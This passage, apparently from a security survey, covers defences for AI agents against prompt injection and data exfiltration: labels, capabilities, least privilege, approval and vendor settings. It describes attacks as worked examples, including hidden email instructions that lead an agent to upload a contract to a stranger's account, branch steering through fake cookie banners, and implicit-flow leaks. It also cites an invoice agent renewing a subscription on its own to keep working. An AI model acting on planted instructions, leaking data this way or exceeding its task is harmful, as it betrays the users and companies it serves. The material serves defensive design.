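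Under these policies, a simple agent that had read one stranger's email could take no further consequential action, because its whole context would be untrusted. FIDES therefore hides restricted data in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, and the planner may read a variable's contents if needed. The planner's context then takes on the variable's label, which limits what the agent can do next.

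Alternatively, the planner can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An answer that short can't contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

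| Setting | No defence | Policies, no variables | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Using variables restored much of the performance lost to the policies, except in the travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%, so the loss should shrink somewhat as models improve.

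The result of zero successful attacks depends on good labels. The labels in this experiment were unusually good because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when a hostile field is labeled trusted.

### A contract in a labelled system

Suppose the contract assistant ran on a system like FIDES. An employee asks it to compare a customer's emailed price list with the contract and save the result in the company's account at the document service. The email also contains a hidden instruction to store the contract in a stranger's account there. The system would keep these labels:

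| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Customer's email | Untrusted | Sales staff and the customer |
| Contract | Trusted | Sales staff and lawyers |
| Comparison | Untrusted | Sales staff |

The software stores the email and the contract in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names. The planner calls the quarantined model for a comparison. That model's input includes the hidden instruction, and the model may follow it, but it has no tools, so at most it can produce a misleading comparison.

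The comparison comes from both documents, so only the sales staff may read it. The planner saves it in a folder that only they can open, which the permitted-flow policy allows. The comparison's text is untrusted, but the company can write the trusted-action policy to cover only the decision to save and the choice of folder, both of which the employee determined.

Now suppose the planner reads the email's instruction and tries to store the contract in the stranger's account. The call fails the trusted-action policy because an untrusted email is in the planner's context. It also fails the permitted-flow policy because the stranger is not on the contract's list of readers. The system refuses the upload before any data leaves, whereas a domain allowlist would have allowed it. Encoding the contract first would not help the attacker, because the encoded copy would have the same label.

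This works only if the system can identify who reads each account and treats any account it doesn't recognise as a stranger's. It must also be able to check the upload. In the running example, a program in the sandbox contacts the document service. If that program received the contract as an ordinary file and opened its own connection, there would be no label to check. The company would have to make uploads a separate tool that the labelled system controls.

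Labels can also disappear between components. *CONTINUITY* (2026) warns that a compromised connector may discard the record of the data's origin before a later check needs it. Even in the permitted case, the document service receives the comparison without its label, so the service's sharing function could still send the file to anyone.

### Getting the lost tasks back

Much of the work in 2026 tries to keep the guarantees while refusing fewer legitimate actions. Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also argues that earlier comparisons were unfair. Researchers compared undefended agents with labelled agents that never asked for help, but a careful company would make an undefended agent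 ask for approval before every consequential action.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which means declaring it trusted. For an email listing ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten, but one careless answer authorises everything in the email. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will notice and refuse hostile actions, which is optimistic given how readily Claude Code users approve requests.

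Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which tries its program on made-up data before running it on real data. The planner may endorse particular data before it has read anything from outside. On the banking tasks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without endorsement, no attacks succeeded on the two models tested, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

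*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) is closer to Hardy's approach. Its agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala, in which code needs a capability to reach a file or the network. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use and rejects code that breaks the rules. The restricted language leaves out features that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler. According to Garby and colleagues, this agent resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across all of AgentDojo. It did not separate the planner from untrusted text, so its defense relied entirely on the compiler's checks.

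### A permitted action can still serve the wrong person

Capabilities don't guarantee that a program uses its authority for the right purpose. Miller and colleagues concede that a program which tries every capability it holds until one works can become a confused deputy again. Hardy's programmers could specify in advance which capability went with which output, but an agent decides this while it runs. If an employee gives the contract assistant capabilities for two customers' contracts, a hostile email might still lead it to copy prices from one customer's contract into a file meant for the other.

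Labels can catch that mistake, because the second customer isn't on the list of people who may read the first one's prices. But they can't help when the user has asked the agent to follow a document. Both of Randori's failures came from the same test, in which a user tells the agent to pay the bill in a file that an attacker has replaced. The agent has to use the file's contents to do its job, and no label distinguishes a genuine bill from a forged one.

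Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. One was the same payment case, which Debenedetti and colleagues place outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's text, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack. Garby and colleagues found that similar attacks still succeeded against four independently built systems, and they take this as a limit of information-flow defences in general. That seems right for the payment case, but the hotel review looks more like a flaw in the benchmark.

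### Somebody has to write the policies

A label is only as accurate as the information used to assign it. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but note that somebody may since have forwarded it to others. The contract assistant's company would have to record which customer each price belongs to and keep those records up to date.

The policies can be fairly general, since FIDES needed only variants of two policies for all of AgentDojo. But some rules are hard to express in a policy that checks one call at a time. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that wants each incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension to CaMeL checks the whole program against such rules before running it. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can try again.

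Better policies would not prevent every refusal. TypeGuard, a labelled agent from another group, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its designers said that no secure policy would allow what many of the tasks require. A company with similar tasks would have to change them or have a person approve them.

CaMeL and FIDES also rely on tool descriptions being trustworthy. *PACE* (2026) addresses agents whose planner receives descriptions that an attacker may have written. Labels on emails and files do not protect against hostile instructions in those descriptions.

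### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL plans its actions before reading documents, so it works poorly when a document determines which actions to take. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks were like this, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. In the other tasks, the agent can choose its actions in advance, though it may have to process text along the way.

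*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In the paper, the planner instead writes a program with a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps never ran. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

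An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program has a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Labels are hard to apply here because a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

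*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests a set of defences called COBRA on attacks designed for this weakness, with GPT-5 as the planner. The full set blocked every attack. When the researchers switched off the protection relevant to each attack, 174 of 199 succeeded, even though the planner still wrote its program from trusted information alone. That is far more than the five that succeeded against CaMeL without policies, probably because these attacks targeted the data instead of the plan.

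FIDES's yes-or-no questions are open to the same kind of steering, because a single bit is enough to choose between two actions. If "yes" leads the contract assistant to approve a discount, the customer who wrote the email only needs to make the answer "yes".

### Leaks through the branch a program takes

A program can also reveal a secret without copying it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses a kind of leak that researchers have known about for decades. Suppose a program has two variables, A and B, that both start as true and aren't secret. If a customer's balance is above some threshold, the program sets A to false. Then, if A is still true, it sets B to false. B therefore ends up true only if the balance is above the threshold, so anyone who can read B learns which side of the threshold the balance is on.

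B ends up true exactly when the balance is high. In that case, the program skips the line that changes B, so the interpreter never marks B as secret. The program can then check B and send an email if it is true, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

A hostile email can't plant this program in CaMeL, because the planner never reads the email. The flaw matters if the planner goes wrong for some other reason, since the policies are supposed to limit the damage even then. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret, one bit at a time.

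Costa and colleagues knowingly left a similar gap in FIDES, which tracks the data that goes into each tool call but not what an observer could learn from the order of the calls. They considered a stricter rule impractical because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects. Randori enforces a rule that covers branches, with a computer-checked proof, and still completed 75% of its banking runs with GPT-5.2. A stricter rule may therefore be more practical than Costa and colleagues expected, at least for banking. Randori's proof still doesn't rule out an observer learning something from whether a program finishes.

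## Least-privilege design: matching access to the task

Labels and capabilities need new software around the agent. A company can also limit what its agent could leak by giving it less access, often with controls the company already has.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principle of least privilege is older than the concept of the confused deputy. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

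Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. A company can follow this rule and still violate least privilege. In the running example, the contract folder checks every request, but the assistant's service account has permission to open every contract, so the checks always pass.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve with agents. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of reusing earlier decisions to save time, because permissions may have changed. They also concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The ticket system can identify the employee whose credentials the assistant uses but not the customer whose email prompted the entry, so it doesn't meet this requirement however often it checks permissions.

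### What a company can limit

The table lists six ways a company could limit the contract assistant's access, and the risks that remain with each.

| What to limit | Example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Only the contract of the customer in the task | Where the assistant may send the contract |
| Tools | No web search | What the other tools may do |
| Operations | Storing files but not sharing them | Whose account receives the files |
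| Account | Only the company's account at the document service | Who can open a file in that account |
| Argument values | Only a folder that sales staff can open | Whether the text in the file belongs there |
| Time | Access ends when the comparison is finished | What the assistant does before then |

It is easy to neglect reviewing an agent's permissions after deployment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool can use all of the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

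Checking each call does not stop an agent from using a permission that it needed last month but no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats the authorisation of single calls and least privilege over an agent's lifetime as different properties.

Checking each call separately can also miss the combined effect of many calls. An employee may have good reasons to open any one contract, but not to have an agent open 500 in an hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies the two main unresolved gaps as limits on aggregation and enforcement while the agent is running.

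A task may not have a single least set of permissions. Suppose one permission opens every file about one customer, and another opens only contracts, but for all customers. Either is enough to compare one price list with one contract. Since neither includes the other, the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant, and the company has to decide which it would rather risk.

### Three frameworks that don't check the values

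Developers often build agents on a framework, ready-made software that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three frameworks to see whether anything checks the values in a tool call before the tool runs: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service.

All three let the developer choose which tools the agent gets. None provides per-call authorisation by default, meaning a check outside the model that a specific tool call and its arguments are allowed. LangChain and LlamaIndex find the tool by the name the model gives and run it with the model's arguments. They may check the format of the arguments, but this would not catch an attacker's account number substituted for a supplier's, because both have the same format.

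Stripe's toolkit also has a list of permitted actions, and the developer can restrict the API key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed tool call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's in a mock payment system. LangChain ran the call, and a companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap.

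Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers an optional component for human approval. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the gap a vulnerability, which is fair, since a framework can't know which accounts a company trusts. But the framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer has supplied a rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusal as the default because people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses them but may not notice when it allows too much.

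### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a program called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It examines each call in five stages:

1. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
2. It compares restricted arguments, such as account numbers, with lists of approved values.
3. For payments and refunds, it checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
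4. For actions that must not run twice, it requires a trusted key that identifies repeats.
5. It allows the call only if every stage passes, and treats any error as a refusal.

No model takes part in deciding whether to allow a call. The people who run the system have to supply the policy, and no part of it may come from a model's output, even output from before the session began. Otherwise, text that corrupts the call might also corrupt the policy.

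ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test set, which included disguised account numbers and misspelled tool names. In an adaptive test, a GLM-5.2 model attacked it for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. The attacker produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, as well as nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

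The fixed set had already found a real bug. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. The program only checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, and that comparison is always false for this value.

Mellafe Zuvic notes that these results cover only the attacks in the set and one attacker with one budget, and that ScopeGate doesn't prevent prompt injection or control what the agent writes to its user. The audit also covered only public code, so Stripe's remote server may have checks of its own.

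The ten legitimate calls are the weakest part of the evidence. If the policy wrongly refused a tenth of a company's ordinary calls, ten calls chosen at random would still all pass about 35% of the time. ScopeGate may cause little disruption to ordinary work, but ten calls are too few to show that.

Lists of approved values also work much better for some arguments than for others. A company can list its suppliers' accounts but not every acceptable sentence for a ticket. An approved value can still be wrong for the task, as when a hostile email causes the agent to replace one approved supplier with another.

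OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The request could still pass every stage of ScopeGate. To prevent this, a company would have to limit the agent to paying approved invoices and require separate approval for new commitments.

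### Working out what a task needs

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) try to calculate which permissions a task requires. They start from OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail already use when a user connects another program. Each scope covers a group of functions.

MiniScope starts with no access. For each request, the agent submits a plan listing the functions to call. MiniScope treats scopes that cover more functions as more sensitive, and finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan. It prompts the user to approve any new ones, then checks every call against the approved set. The agent never holds the user's credentials.

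The calculation is useful even without the rest of the system. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with what their advertised functions needed, and found six that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The connector appeared read-only to users, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete emails. The figures date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

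When asked to choose the minimum permissions, language models picked sets that covered 1.03 to 2.19 times as many functions as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the complexity of the task. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the agent's running time, not counting the time users spent on approvals.

The plan comes from the agent, though, which Zhu and colleagues don't trust. If a hostile email has influenced the plan, MiniScope will correctly find the smallest set of permissions needed to carry out the attacker's request. The user then has to notice that something is wrong when asked for permission, but won't be asked if they approved the necessary scope earlier. MiniScope isn't designed to stop misuse within an approved scope, and a scope for sending Slack messages typically lets the agent message anyone in the workspace.

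Counting functions is also a rough measure of danger, since one permission to send mail could do more harm than ten to read calendars. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues use their cost model to pick one set without discussing whether others would be equally minimal.

MiniScope adapts to the task but doesn't check the values in a call, so it would work well with ScopeGate, which does. Somebody has to write ScopeGate's policy, though, and the policy doesn't change with the task. Zhu and colleagues considered limiting a Slack permission to one channel or recipient, but they made this optional because they feared users would stop reading such detailed requests.

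### Rules for combining access

A permission that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with another. David C describes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

Under this rule, the contract assistant could still open a customer's contract and compare prices after reading his email, because the customer may see his own contract. It could not open other customers' contracts or the sales team's notes on how far to lower the price, even though an employee might reasonably want those notes before replying. After reading a web page by an unknown author, the assistant could use only what is open to everyone.

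The company would also have to know who really sent each email. Lowering the assistant's privileges doesn't remove what it has already read. If it had opened another customer's contract earlier in the session, those prices would still be in its context when it wrote to the first customer. To prevent this, the company would need to start a new session for each email or use information-flow labels.

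Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to a whole session. Unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it, an agent may have at most two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property is broader. Deleting a file counts, even if no data leaves.

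Each permitted pair rules out some useful work. Meta's examples include a travel assistant (A and B) that can search the web with access to the user's private details but must ask before making any booking. A research assistant (A and C) can browse and fill in forms freely but doesn't have the user's logins, so it can't research anything that requires them. An internal coding agent (B and C) can change production systems without approval but can read only material from authors the company trusts, so it couldn't look up an error message on a public forum.

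The contract assistant has all three properties. It needs A to read customers' mail and B to read contracts, so the only practical choice is to restrict C by having an employee approve each ticket, or at least each one that anyone outside the team could read. Strictly applied, the rule requires approval for every ticket, because writing one changes state.

Deciding whether an agent has one of the properties in Meta's rule can be difficult. Meta suggests restricting the travel assistant to web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composes. The assistant's choice of links could still leak short facts, as with the Claude web tool. Meta also cautions that users may blindly confirm warnings, and it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

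A developer can apply Meta's rule when choosing an agent's tools, before knowing who will write to the agent. The rule David C passes on can be used only once the writer's identity is known, but it distinguishes a customer asking about his own contract from a stranger.

### Restricting the account and protecting the key

An allowlist can't stop an agent from using somebody else's account on a permitted host. Large cloud providers offered controls for this before agents were common, because employees could also copy company files to personal accounts.

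On Amazon Web Services, a company can send its traffic to a storage service through a private connection called an endpoint, and attach a policy to the endpoint that allows requests only to storage the company owns. With Microsoft's tenant restrictions, the company's proxy adds a list of approved organisations to login requests, and Microsoft refuses access to any other organisation. Anthropic's Tenant Restrictions for Claude work similarly.

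These controls don't help when an agent runs on its vendor's servers, outside the company's network, or when the service doesn't support them. They also don't limit what an agent can do within the company's own account. They would block an upload to a stranger's storage, but a request to share a file from the company's storage might succeed unless the policy also restricts operations.

A related precaution is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic observes that credentials can't leave a sandbox they never entered, whether the threat comes from a user, an attacker or the model itself. In the phishing exercise, this precaution would have kept the employee's cloud credentials from Claude Code. It doesn't help against an attacker who supplies their own key, as in the Cowork case.

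OpenAI recommends going further by having the software create a token at the start of each task, tied to the user, the agent and the purpose. The software then exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one action, and keeps them out of the model's context. A stolen credential would soon be useless. Stopping an agent doesn't invalidate tokens it has already passed to another service, so if something goes wrong, credentials must still be cancelled separately.

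### Human approval

Most of these designs ask a person to approve actions that the rules can't decide. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't show whether users were careless. Judging that would require the share of harmful requests they refused. Anthropic also observed that users' attention declined, which is more worrying.

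The sandbox reduces approval requests by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 now sees 16. This is probably the best way a sandbox can help with approval, because removing the requests that don't need a person lets the user give more attention to those that do.

Anthropic also lets a model approve commands in Claude Code's auto mode. This classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted.

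Suppose one command in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 100,000 commands, auto mode's classifier would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and miss 17. It would also block about 400 harmless commands, nearly five for every overeager one it caught. For a busy programmer, that is far better than approving every command by hand. But the 17% miss rate can't be applied to prompt injection, because an attacker, unlike an overeager agent, would try to get past the classifier. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for it.

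MiniScope would ask for approval less often than a system that treats every function separately. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that users would have to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Even 18% would mean many interruptions for someone who uses an agent all day.

The content of an approval request matters as well as its frequency. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The Cowork case suggests that reviewers should also see the account. Anthropic says office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands, and that administrators should set fixed limits for them instead.

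### Lockdown Mode

Some vendors now offer such restrictions as product settings. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's business, education and healthcare plans. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, though OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

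Lockdown Mode restricts how data can leave, but hostile text may still get in. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Agent mode and deep research are off, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or fetch images from the web. A user who needs today's prices, or a report that draws on dozens of current sources, has to turn the mode off, which personal users can do for a single chat.

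Connected apps are the difficult part for companies. In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn them off, and administrators have to choose which actions to allow. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page advises against allowing any action that writes data, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the effect. This is the right test for an exfiltration channel, but it is hard to apply. For example, the administrator of a ticket system would have to know who reads each kind of ticket and whether other software copies tickets elsewhere.

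The setting has no effect on network access in Codex, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents all exfiltration.

### Chrome's origin sets

Limiting access is harder for an agent in a browser such as Google's Chrome, because the agent may need any website and can act through the user's logins. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes an allowlist that changes with each task.

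For each task, a gating function decides which origins (roughly, websites as the browser identifies them) are relevant and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read from origins in the first set, and may read, click and type on those in the second. The function isn't given web content, so a hostile page can't directly cause it to add an origin. If the agent composes a web address itself, a separate check allows the address only if it is already known and public.

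If the allowlist were matched to each task, a shopping agent could read recipes on one site and fill a basket on another, but it couldn't open the user's webmail. A fixed allowlist that covered every user's tasks would have to permit far more.

The design still limits access by destination, so if the task requires writing to a site where strangers also have accounts, the origin sets don't control which account or function the agent uses there. A model also helps decide which sites are relevant, and it can make mistakes. Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the second set, because it wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before tightening them.

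Parker adds human confirmation for the riskiest steps. Chrome prompts the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and the agent tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. These prompts will probably be rare enough that people read them, except for people who use the agent mainly for shopping.

### Official guidance

The guidance from ASD's ACSC in Australia and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is stricter than any of these products. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

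Following the agencies' advice literally would rule out the contract assistant, since contracts are sensitive. Many companies already give agents much more access than that. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier. It argues that the benefits lost by not using capable agents have also grown. The agencies' advice is safe, but a company that has decided to let an agent read contracts will find their specific warnings more useful.

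An agent that installs security updates might have permission to write anywhere on company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group could then ask it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent would delete the logs because its own permissions allow it. If it could write only where updates go, it could still install them but could not delete the logs.

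More detailed standards are still in progress. NIST has a project on agent identity and authorisation, and a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common software risks, has published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. OpenAI cites the NIST initiative and the OWASP list among frameworks being adapted to agents. It also cites a proposed internet standard for agent authentication and authorisation, which was still an individual draft in August 2026.

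### The contract assistant, redesigned

The company could redesign its assistant as follows. The last column gives the work that each change makes slower or impossible.

| Part | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer mailbox | Reads all incoming mail | Reads the conversation the employee selects | Can't sort mail overnight or spot related messages |
| Contract folder | Opens every contract through a service account | Opens one customer's contract, if the employee may see it, until the task ends | Comparing customers needs a separate task that reads no outside mail |
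| Ticket system | Writes any ticket or comment the employee could | Writes internal drafts; the employee posts them | Someone has to read every draft |
| Document service | Uses every function the key allows | Stores, converts and edits files in one staff-only folder of the company's account | Employees share files by hand, and new functions wait for a review |
| Package registry | Sends any request to the host | Downloads approved packages | An unusual file format may have to wait for approval |
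| Credentials | Long-lived keys within the agent's reach | Short-lived credentials that a proxy adds outside the sandbox | The company has to run the proxy, and long tasks may stop for renewal |

These limits would stop the three harmful requests to the document service described earlier. The proxy would block storing a contract in a stranger's account, and the sharing function would be unavailable. The company would not have to detect the third request, which adds one customer's prices to a file that another customer can open, because the assistant could open only one customer's contract during the task and could save files only where staff can read them.

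A hostile email can still spoil the comparison, for example by causing the assistant to overlook a price increase and send the employee a misleading draft through permitted channels. Restricting access can't prevent this, because the assistant needs both the email and the contract to do the work.

The company also has to consider whether employees will work around the restrictions. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. An employee tired of waiting for a package might paste the contract into a personal chatbot account, where the restrictions in the table don't apply.
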